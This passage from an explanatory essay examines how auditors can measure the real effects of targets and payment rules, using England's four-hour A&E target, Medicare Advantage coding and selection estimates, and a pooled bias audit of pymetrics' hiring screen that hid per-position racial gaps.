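The next step was to find out whether the target also changed their treatment. Hospitals admit an unusually large share of the patients who leave A&E just before four hours, but that alone proves little. Complicated cases take longer, so hurrying them puts more seriously ill people into the hour before the deadline, even if doctors make the same decisions about them as they would have made later. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. They call a change in the decisions themselves the distortion effect. To separate the two, they calculated the admission rate that the new mix of patients would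 produce on its own:

expected rate = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × b

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left then anyway. Without the target, those patients would be admitted at rate a, and patients who would have stayed longer would be admitted at rate b. The waiting-time curves give ρ, and similar curves fitted to admission rates give a and b. The distortion effect is the observed admission rate minus the expected rate.

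Suppose 100 patients leave in that hour, of whom 60 would have left then anyway and 40 would have stayed longer. Without the target, doctors would have admitted 30 percent of the 60 and 50 percent of the 40, so the expected admission rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 percent. If the hospital admits 43 patients, the target caused five extra admissions. An auditor who compared 43 percent with 30 percent would attribute 13 extra admissions to the target.

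### More admissions and fewer deaths

The same calculation works for tests, costs and deaths. For patients who left between three and four hours, Gruber and colleagues estimated these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of the target | Compared with the expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12.2% |
| Tests in A&E, per patient | +0.1 | +4.6% |
| Cost of hospital stays over 30 days, per patient | +$126 | +5% |
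| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

Many of the extra admissions seem to have served mainly to meet the four-hour target, since they brought no significant increase in procedures or in the time patients spent on wards. The government also paid hospitals for them. But about one fewer patient in every 250 died within 30 days, and after a year deaths were 3.1 percent lower than expected. The version that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye published in 2023 has the same headline figures of 21 minutes and 14 percent.

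If the benefit lasts one year and brings no further costs after the first 30 days, each year of life saved cost about $43,000. That is just above the British benchmark the economists give, $28,000 to $42,000 for a year of life, and well below the $100,000 common in American studies.

The spike at four hours is good evidence that hospitals responded to the target, but it can't show whether the response harmed anyone. An auditor needs an outside measure, such as deaths, to determine that. An auditor who looked only at the spike and the extra admissions could easily have concluded that the target was bad for patients.

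Deaths could have fallen because patients got care sooner or because more of them were admitted to a ward. To find out which, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. The target cut waits most for the most serious diagnoses. Deaths also fell most for these diagnoses, but admissions rose no more than for others. They also compared days when wards were full with days when wards had space. On full days the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effects on waits and deaths were about the same. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits were the reason deaths fell. Gruber and colleagues acknowledged on VoxEU that this part of their evidence is not causal, since the groups may differ in other ways.

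### How well the assumptions hold up

The estimates rely on the target having no effect on patients outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes. If staff left a patient who needed two hours of care to hurry one who was approaching four hours, the estimates would include the time saved for the second patient but omit the time lost by the first. Gruber and colleagues found that staff did shift their attention in this way, but only within the affected range. When several patients were close to the deadline, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours waited longer, but those likely to leave within three hours did not. Setting the lower limit anywhere between 160 and 200 minutes also made little difference to the results.

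The assumption that is harder to defend is that staff did not favor healthier patients when choosing whom to hurry. If they chose the healthiest of those who would have stayed past four hours, the expected death rate would be too high and the estimate would overstate the fall in deaths. The economists tested this with characteristics that the target cannot change, such as age. If the assumption held, the average age of patients leaving before four hours should match the formula's prediction, and it did. So did the share who had come by ambulance and the risk of death predicted from age, sex, medical history and mode of arrival.

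The hurried patients did not match the prediction on two characteristics. Slightly more of them were women, and their index of earlier illness was 4 percent higher than predicted. The difference in earlier illness should make the study understate the benefit, because sicker patients are more likely to die.

But doctors can see things that the records leave out. The predicted risk explains only about 6 percent of the variation in deaths. A low figure is normal for a rare event, but it means doctors could still have picked patients who looked well. Gruber and colleagues reply that doctors had little chance to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients nearing the deadline at any time and about as many doctors on shift. This is a good reason to believe deaths fell, although the true reduction could be somewhat more or less than 14 percent.

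The comparison case also removes only the deadline and keeps the same hospitals, staff and computer systems, so it cannot show whether introducing the target in 2004 was worth the full cost. Counting deaths after a hospital visit misses pain, indignity and deaths at home that happened because the nearest ambulance was queueing outside A&E.

### Harm to particular patients

The best-known case of harm occurred at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Between 2005 and 2009, some patients there lay in soiled bedding or went without help to eat and drink. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported in 2009 that A&E doctors had left seriously ill patients to deal with minor cases that were about to exceed four hours. In 2013 a public inquiry chaired by the barrister Robert Francis blamed the failures partly on the trust's focus on access targets, its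 finances and its bid for foundation trust status, which gives a trust more independence.

Stafford is an example of the switching between patients that Gruber and colleagues looked for in the national data. Their study began two years after the period the inquiry examined, and it estimated an average across 184 departments, which could show a benefit even if patients in one department were seriously harmed. The inquiry had no comparison case, and the trust had also cut staff to save money, so nobody can say how much of the suffering would have happened without the target.

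Bevan and Hood describe a case, from a parliamentary report, that is easier to trace to a target. A large hospital met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Waiting times for new patients could not have revealed this harm, which was discovered because staff filled in incident forms for all patients, including those the target did not cover.

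### Performance since the hospitals began to miss the target

The NHS last met the 95 percent standard in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and rose to 74.9 percent in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* reports 74.4 percent for September 2026, the latest month it covers.

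The national percentage combines very different services. In 2025–26, major emergency departments met the four-hour target for 60.9 percent of visits, while urgent treatment centres and other units for minor cases met it for about 97 percent. The minor units now handle 37 percent of visits, up from 32 percent in 2011–12. If their share had not changed, the same performance in each type of unit would have produced a national figure of about 73.4 percent. The shift towards minor units therefore adds about a point and a half without anyone being treated faster.

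The formal standard is still 95 percent, but since 2023 NHS England, which oversees the service, has set lower interim targets. Those for 2024, 2025 and 2026 applied only to March. Performance is usually worst in winter, and a one-month target gives hospitals a reason to concentrate their efforts on that month, as some did during the measured weeks of the early 2000s. In March 2026 the NHS reached 77.1 percent, which was below the target of 78 but more than two points above its average for the year. The next target, 82 percent according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), is for March 2027, so the incentive remains. The 85 percent target for 2028–29 is a yearly average, which should remove the incentive.

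Under a four-hour deadline, a hospital also gets no credit for treating someone after five hours instead of eleven. The share of patients who spend 12 hours or more in A&E has risen from about 3 percent before the pandemic to about 10 percent. The National Audit Office estimates from unvalidated data that more than 500,000 patients waited over 24 hours in 2025. NHS England set its first numerical limit on 12-hour waits in 2025, at 10 percent of visits, and met it in 2025–26 with more than three times the pre-pandemic share of long waits.

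The number of long waits also depends on when timing starts. In January 2026, 71,517 patients waited more than 12 hours after a doctor had decided to admit them, but 192,168 spent more than 12 hours in A&E from arrival, according to the NHS Confederation's *NHS waiting lists fall but patients facing record waits in A&Es*. The larger number includes people who went home without needing a bed, but it is still the better measure of time spent in A&E because a hospital can't reduce it by delaying the decision to admit.

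Long waits are associated with more deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. The Office for National Statistics found that people who spend 12 hours or more in A&E are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spend two. Patients with complicated illnesses tend to wait longer, so some of this difference may reflect how ill they already were. The bunching study handles that problem better, but its estimates apply to waits near four hours, not 12.

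Much of the delay starts outside A&E. Patients can't move to a ward until a bed is free, and 92 percent of beds were occupied in 2025–26. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave took up 14.7 percent of bed days. NHS England collects the reasons for late discharges only for patients who have been in hospital for at least a week, so the national data don't include the reasons for the rest.

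The NHS began a national count of patients waiting for a bed in a corridor only in May 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026) reports that emergency departments recorded an average of 2,718 cases a day lasting more than 45 minutes in October, and that 19 trusts accounted for almost 43 percent of them. These cases amount to about 3 in every 100 visits. UA.News' *Vulnerable patients were placed in corridors at 56% of England's trusts* reports that a Royal College of Emergency Medicine survey in early November put the share at about one in five patients. The official count leaves out shorter stays, and the 3 percent is a share of all visits, including those to minor units, but the gap is wide enough to need an independent check.

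Corridor care will become a key measure of hospital performance in April 2027, and the government wants to end the practice by December 2028. Hospitals will then have a reason to move patients at 44 minutes, or to relabel part of a corridor as a ward, much as some relabelled trolleys in the early 2000s. Auditors will have nearly a year of figures from before April 2027, whereas Gruber and colleagues had no comparable figures from before the four-hour target.

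## Medicare Advantage: valid diagnoses and excess payments

Medicare Advantage insurers can raise their income from the government just by recording their members' illnesses more completely, whereas an English hospital that games a waiting target has to do something questionable, such as holding patients in ambulances.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer covers the care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress, reviews the programme every year. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 55 percent of eligible people had a private plan in 2025, and payments to insurers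 will reach $615 billion in 2026.

If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would try to avoid sick people. Medicare therefore uses risk adjustment, which multiplies a base rate by a risk score to match payments to the expected cost of each insurer's members. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the score from personal characteristics such as age and sex and from the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.0. Under the written rule, every diagnosis must come from a hospital stay or a visit to a health professional, and the patient's medical record must support it.

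### Why a true diagnosis can lead to an excess payment

MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man. In 2022 Medicare would have paid an insurer $6,726 a year for his age and sex, plus $1,284 if he had diabetes without complications. If the insurer also recorded vascular disease, it would have received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630.

The extra payment may be too high even if the man really has vascular disease, because CMS estimates the price of each condition from claims in traditional Medicare. Doctors there are paid mostly for procedures and have little reason to record every diagnosis. The cost of treating unrecorded conditions is still in the data, so the model attributes it to other factors.

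Suppose that basic care costs $8,000 a year for each of 100 patients, and that 20 of them have a condition that adds $3,000. The average cost is $8,600. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the condition in only 10 of the 20. The patients with the diagnosis cost $11,000 each, while the other 90 cost $8,333 on average because 10 of them are also ill. The model therefore sets a base payment of $8,333 and a price of $2,667 for the diagnosis. An insurer that enrols the same 100 patients and correctly records all 20 cases receives, per patient,

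8,333 + 0.2 × 2,667 ≈ $8,867

That is $267 more than their care would cost in traditional Medicare, although every diagnosis is true.

Coding intensity is the extent to which private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. Congress requires CMS to reduce private plans' risk scores to allow for it, and the minimum reduction has been about 5.9 percent since 2018. If a patient would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare but scores 1.10 in a private plan, the insurer's payment reflects a score of

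1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.035

Medicare still pays 3.5 percent too much for this patient. A cut of 9.1 percent would remove the excess, but CMS has never cut more than the legal minimum. The cut is also the same for every insurer, so an insurer that records diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does is paid 5.9 percent too little.

Competition makes it hard for an insurer to record fewer diagnoses than its rivals. An insurer that offers to provide care for less than a maximum set by Medicare gets part of the difference as a rebate, which it uses mainly for extra benefits that attract members. MedPAC compares three hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 and a middling quality rating gets a monthly rebate of $15 per member. With the top quality rating, it would get $49. A plan with the middling rating that records enough diagnoses to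 raise its risk score to 1.03 gets $52.

### Checking diagnoses one at a time

CMS checks compliance through risk-adjustment data-validation (RADV) audits. Auditors take a sample of an insurer's members and look in their medical records for evidence of each diagnosis. If they find no evidence for a diagnosis, the insurer has to return the money it received for it.

These audits have recovered very little. For 2007, they found overpayment rates well above 10 percent in most of the contracts they examined, but CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts because it limited its claims to the 7,437 people in the samples. It carried out no audits for the next three years. Kaiser Health News later obtained summaries of 90 audits from 2011 to 2013, 71 of which found net overpayments.

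In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of an insurer's members, starting with payments for 2018. The rule also dropped an allowance, announced in 2012, for looser documentation in traditional Medicare. The allowance matters because CMS calculates the price of each condition from traditional Medicare's claims. If those claims also contain unsupported diagnoses, removing such diagnoses only from private plans could leave insurers underpaid.

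In May 2025 CMS said it would audit every contract, and selected 355 for 2019. But the insurer Humana had sued over the 2023 rule, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. The court ruled that CMS had changed its reasons for dropping the allowance between the proposed and final versions, and had not properly discussed the costs and benefits for insurers that had relied on the earlier policy. By March 2026 CMS had filed a notice of appeal but had not proposed a replacement, so it was uncertain how much the expanded audits could recover.

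Even a fully enforced rule would leave the payment for a true diagnosis untouched. A record review and a comparison of whole populations look for different problems:

| | Diagnosis equally common in traditional Medicare | Diagnosis more common in private plans |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record supports it | Neither method finds a problem | Only the population comparison shows an excess |
| Medical record doesn't support it | Only the record review finds an overpayment | Both methods find a problem |

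Nobody knows how the excess payments divide between the two boxes on the right. MedPAC lists fraudulent data as one cause of higher coding, and several lawsuits allege that insurers searched medical records for new diagnoses while ignoring evidence that existing ones were wrong. An auditor therefore can't call private plans compliant just because valid diagnoses could produce the same excess, or use the excess as a measure of fraud. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Medicare would still overpay if every diagnosis were valid.

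Many insurers find diagnoses by sending nurses to members' homes for health assessments, or by paying staff to search medical charts for conditions that doctors left off their claims. In records from 2022, MedPAC found 5.7 million conditions that appeared only in a health assessment, including those done at annual check-ups, and 9.0 million that appeared only in a chart review. No other record showed a doctor or hospital treating these conditions that year. The two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of all coding intensity.

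CMS has begun to restrict these sources. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* describes a proposal to stop paying for diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers do not tie to a particular visit. American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage* reports that CMS finalised policies in 2026 to exclude diagnoses from certain sources.

### Comparing whole populations

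MedPAC estimates what Medicare would have spent on members of private plans if they had been in traditional Medicare. It builds this estimate in three parts, without reviewing medical charts.

It starts by comparing payments with traditional Medicare's spending on people in the same county with the same risk score:

base comparison = Σ pᵢ / Σ (ȳ × rᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the payment for member i, rᵢ is that member's risk score, and ȳ is traditional Medicare's average spending in the member's county, adjusted to a risk score of 1.0. For 2026 the result is 99.4 percent, which means payments are about $3 billion lower than traditional Medicare's spending would be. But this calculation assumes the risk scores are accurate, and the other two parts correct for errors in them.

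One error comes from favourable selection, the tendency of people who choose private plans to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before they join. They may be healthier in ways the score misses, or simply less inclined to see a doctor. MedPAC measures this among people who spent at least two full years in traditional Medicare before switching. It divides each person's actual spending in the last year before the switch, y, by the predicted amount:

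S = y / (ȳ × r)

Someone who cost $9,000 when the score predicted $10,000 has an S of 90 percent. Unusually low spending tends to move back towards the average, so MedPAC can't assume that S stays the same. It matches people who switched to Medicare Advantage with people who stayed in traditional Medicare and had a similar S at the start. It also matches them on time of death and, for those who lived longer, on eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It then applies the change in S among those who stayed to those who switched.

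This direct evidence covers 8 million people, or 26 percent of private-plan members without kidney failure. MedPAC assigns the other members the average S of comparable switchers who joined in the same year. Overall S was 91 percent for 2023, so selection raised payments by 1/0.91 − 1, or about 10 percent.

The last part is coding intensity. MedPAC (2023) lists the four averages it uses, which are the ordinary risk score and a score calculated only from demographic characteristics, for both private plans and traditional Medicare:

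coding intensity = (private risk score / traditional risk score) ÷ (private demographic score / traditional demographic score) − 1

If risk scores are 16 percent higher in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but members' demographics predict a difference of only 5 percent, coding intensity is 1.16 / 1.05 − 1, or about 10 percent. The method assumes that groups with the same mix of age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in institutions are equally ill on average.

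Evidence from outside the payment system mostly supports this assumption. In a 2025 study, Oseran and colleagues used laboratory tests and medical records to compare people of similar age and sex in private plans and traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease were not. In the data that determine payments, however, insurers report obesity 96 percent more often and one stage of kidney disease 56 percent more often. Another study that MedPAC describes followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices. Their risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years, but the patients used no more care, and scores calculated from their medicines did not rise.

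For 2026, MedPAC projects coding intensity of 10.3 percent, or about 4 percent after the statutory cut. That adds $22 billion to payments, and favourable selection adds $57 billion. After subtracting the base difference of $3 billion, MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay $76 billion, or 14 percent, more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

### Drift from 2016 to 2026

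MedPAC has applied its current method to earlier years, so the trend does not come from changes in the method. The table shows how much each part raised or lowered payments, as a percentage of what traditional Medicare would have spent. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The figures for 2024 to 2026 are partly or wholly projections.

| Year | Base comparison | Favourable selection | Coding, after the cut | Total |
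|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3 | +10 | +2 | +15 |
| 2017 | +1 | +10 | +2 | +13 |
| 2018 | 0 | +9 | +4 | +13 |
| 2019 | +2 | +10 | +4 | +16 |
| 2020 | +9 | +11 | +5 | +25 |
| 2021 | −2 | +10 | +7 | +15 |
| 2022 | 0 | +11 | +10 | +20 |
| 2023 | +1 | +10 | +10 | +21 |
| 2024 | 0 | +11 | +8 | +18 |
| 2025 | 0 | +11 | +6 | +17 |
| 2026 | −1 | +11 | +4 | +14 |

The total is a poor measure of drift. It jumped in 2020 because the pandemic disrupted spending, then fell back. Selection accounts for most of the excess in most years but has barely changed. The drift came from coding, which rose from 2 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023, while the statutory cut stayed almost the same.

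The fall since then is mainly due to a new risk model, Version 28 (V28). CMS used it to calculate a third of each payment in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and the whole payment in 2026. V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially open to strategic use, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026). V28 also sets the same payment for diabetes with or without complications, because private plans had reported complications far more often.

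MedPAC calculated 2024 risk scores under both models and found coding intensity of about 18 percent under the old model and 9 percent under V28. Coding intensity generally fell most for the insurers that coded most heavily, with an average drop of 11.5 percentage points for those at 20 to 25 percent under the old model. But the change varied widely even among insurers that started at similar levels. Three that were between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old model were at 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28.

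Insurers still differ widely in coding intensity. In 2024, even with V28 partly in use, eight exceeded 20 percent, while 16 percent of members were in plans with coding intensity below the statutory cut. AJMC (2025) reports that in 2021, before V28, UnitedHealth Group got 42 percent of the $33 billion that a study attributed to differences in coding. It had 27 percent of private plans' members that year.

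It is still unclear whether V28 has stopped the drift or only interrupted it. MedPAC had expected insurers to adapt quickly and narrow the difference between the models to 6.9 points in 2024, but the difference was 8.8 points. That is encouraging, though it is only one year of data from a model that was not yet fully in force. After an earlier model removed some diagnoses in 2014, coding intensity grew faster than usual. Fiedler (2026) also warns in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* that the gap has tended to grow when policy did not change.

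### The dispute over coding

In early 2026, CMS leaders published a much lower estimate of the coding excess, 1.5 to 2 percent after the statutory cut. They used 2022 data to calculate what coding intensity would have been if V28 had already applied. Buck (2026) contrasts this result with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10 percent and concludes that MedPAC's methodology has major flaws. Buck wrote the memo, *MedPAC*, for the Better Medicare Alliance, which defends Medicare Advantage.

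But the CMS leaders used MedPAC's own method. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that CMS and MedPAC both put the excess at 10 percent for 2022 under the risk model then in force. The memo contrasts two risk models, so the contrast does not show that MedPAC measured coding badly.

The smaller remaining difference, between 2 percent and MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026, comes from the choice of year. The CMS leaders' result implies coding intensity of about 8 percent before the cut. MedPAC assumes that coding intensity grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, the rate it observed from 2023 to 2024. Four years of growth at that rate would raise 8 percent to nearly 11 percent, slightly above MedPAC's projection of 10.3. The lower estimate also assumes that insurers did not change their behaviour in response to V28, so Adler and colleagues think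 it probably overstates V28's effect. MedPAC's figure is the better guide to payments in 2026, but it depends on one year's growth.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS's decision to keep the cut at 5.9 percent is evidence that coding intensity is not much higher than that. The argument is weak because CMS chose the minimum every year, even as the measured gap rose and fell. The CMS leaders' own paper also found an excess after the cut.

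Critics have better grounds for complaining that the estimates change. MedPAC first put the total excess for 2024 at 23 percent, or $88 billion (Albanese, 2024, *Digging into MedPAC's Medicare Advantage Estimates*), but now puts it at 18 percent. It also cut its estimate of coding intensity for 2025 from 16.4 to 12.5 percent, partly because V28 had a larger effect than expected and partly because coding grew more slowly. Congress should treat the current year's figure as a forecast and give more weight to years for which MedPAC has full data.

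### The dispute over selection

Favorable selection accounts for more money than coding, and its estimate relies on a larger assumption than the coding estimate does. About three-quarters of members are outside the group that MedPAC can measure directly. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, tested how the estimate changes when researchers account for these members differently. All work for Humana, which gains from a lower estimate, but they describe their method in enough detail for readers to judge it.

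The researchers first tried to reproduce MedPAC's 2025 method and found that selection raised payments by 8.2 to 8.8 percent between 2020 and 2022. They then used insurers' records to price members' care at traditional Medicare's rates, and compared members who had switched from traditional Medicare with those who had not. Members who had not switched cost more than switchers with the same risk score, especially at younger ages. Including this difference reduced the estimate to between 4.9 and 5.8 percent.

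MedPAC's data come from before people joined a private plan, so insurers can't have influenced the data, but they leave out most members. Bozzi and colleagues observe the missing members, but only after they joined. If insurers record fewer diagnoses for these members than for switchers, their risk scores will be too low and they will look expensive for their scores. Gaps in insurers' records could also distort the comparison. Studies of people's spending before they became eligible for Medicare found that those who went straight into private plans had cost less than those who chose traditional Medicare, which supports MedPAC. One study found a difference of 13 percent, and another, of people on Medicaid, found 23 percent.

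The data company Inovalon, with support from the insurers' association, concluded instead that private plans attract costlier members and save Medicare money. Its study followed 10,287 people who had been insured continuously before they turned 65, joined a private plan within three months and stayed for two years. The USC Schaeffer Center objects that this sample leaves out most kinds of members, including people with disabilities and those who joined later. The objection is convincing, although Paul Ginsburg, who co-wrote it, was vice chair of MedPAC until 2022 and has published his own high estimate of selection.

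Insurers also argue that MedPAC ignores the value of the extra benefits, which rebates fund at an average of $2,660 per member in 2026. These benefits don't change the amount of extra Medicare spending, but they matter in deciding whether it is worthwhile. MedPAC says it lacks data on how much members use them. It estimates that the excess payments add about $175 a year to the premium of each person in Medicare, including those in traditional Medicare, who don't get the benefits. When Medicare began paying private plans by risk in 1985, it set their rates at 95 percent of traditional spending so that taxpayers would share in the savings. Later policies raised payments, partly to bring private plans to more areas.

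Combining the rival estimates shows how much depends on the disputed assumptions. If selection in 2026 were 40 percent lower than MedPAC projects, the largest reduction Bozzi and colleagues found, it would add about $34 billion to excess payments, and coding at 1.5 percent would add about $8 billion. After subtracting the base difference of $3 billion, Medicare would still pay about $39 billion, or 7 percent, more than traditional Medicare would have cost.

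## A hiring screen that passed its bias audit

MedPAC found excess payments by adding up records that looked correct one at a time, but in hiring, adding up records can hide a problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Earlier audits, which averaged results across jobs, had found no racial gap large enough to concern a US regulator. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found such a gap for Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could check.

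### How the screen works

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from random profiles in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 41.8 percent of applications got no recommendation. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so employers were unlikely to consider the ones that weren't recommended.

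The written objective of pymetrics' hiring screen was to recommend people who resemble a client's current employees, within a limit on how far selection rates could differ between groups. For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics applied this limit during training. Pymetrics funded the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the 2026 study, explains that the screen's purpose was to give people a fairer chance at each job than résumé screening does.

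### Pooled and per-position results

US agencies usually look for discrimination in hiring with the four-fifths rule. It compares the share of each group that an employer selects with the share of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disproportionately excludes a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

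Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which clearly passes the four-fifths rule. But the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, and this ratio combines 1,746 positions at 156 companies. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

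| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants made up 10.62 percent of positions but received 25.87 percent of Black applicants' applications, or 39,986. If the models had recommended every group in the affected positions at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

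People already cite the 25.87 percent loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives it as a share of Black applicants, but the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.70 percent.

A position counted only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to put down to chance. The test statistic is

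z = (h − g) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

where g is the group's selection rate, h is the highest group's rate, n and m are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a stricter cut-off designed to keep these to about 5 percent of the positions they flagged. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82.

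The comparison with the highest group could also produce false alarms, because a group sometimes comes top by luck, but luck can't explain most of the 82. It would produce low ratios for White and Hispanic applicants as well, and the test flagged only four and six positions for them, respectively.

### How pooling hides a failure

Suppose pymetrics screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each.

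| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, with a z of 2.8, but the pooled result passes easily because Black applicants did better for the warehouse job. Someone who wants to work in finance gains nothing from that. Bana told Smith that the study found roughly this pattern.

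Pooling can hide adverse impact even when Black applicants do worse in every job. Suppose one job recommends 80 percent of White applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, while a more selective job recommends 40 and 30 percent. Both have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. If 80 percent of Black applicants but only 40 percent of White applicants choose the easier job, the pooled rates are

Black: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 percent

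White: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56 percent

The pooled ratio is 0.96. It mixes the software's treatment of applicants with their choice of job.

Sorting positions by occupation doesn't solve the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with averages below the threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and these came from ten positions or fewer.

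### What the per-position results can support

The study doesn't explain why models that pymetrics had adjusted for fairness still produced these gaps. Real applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone near the poverty line may have learned to treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. The models also select applicants who resemble each client's current staff, who may not be diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for any of this.

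It also has no comparison case for the screen as a whole. Stanford HAI's summary says the tools "increase racial bias", but nobody measured how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with fictitious résumés that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. That experiment compared equally qualified candidates. Adverse impact is a difference in selection rates whatever its cause, so the 7 percent is not a benchmark for the 10.62 percent.

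Missing data is a larger weakness. About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count affected applicants whose race was unrecorded, and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower in the full data.

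Even the pooled pass depends on how the models treated applicants who did not state their race. Suppose 40 percent of Black applicants stated their race, and the models recommended 52.5 percent of them but only 40 percent of the Black applicants who did not. The true rate for Black applicants would be 0.4 × 52.5 + 0.6 × 40 = 45 percent. If the White rate stayed at 58.3 percent, the ratio would be 0.77, and the screen would fail.

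The legal meaning of the results is uncertain too. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, so US law may not cover many of the positions. Where it does, an employer's liability can depend on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the business equally well, which the researchers could not test. A 2025 executive order has also put this branch of discrimination law under review.

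### What New York City asks auditors to compute

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from using hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. It was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues.

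For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. For software that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The summary must also give the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

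The city's worked example has the same flaw as the pooled test. A vendor collects data from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of it, without separating jobs or employers. 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants pass the screen, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.84. An employer that already uses the software can rely on a shared audit as long as it has contributed its own data, which may be a small part of the total.

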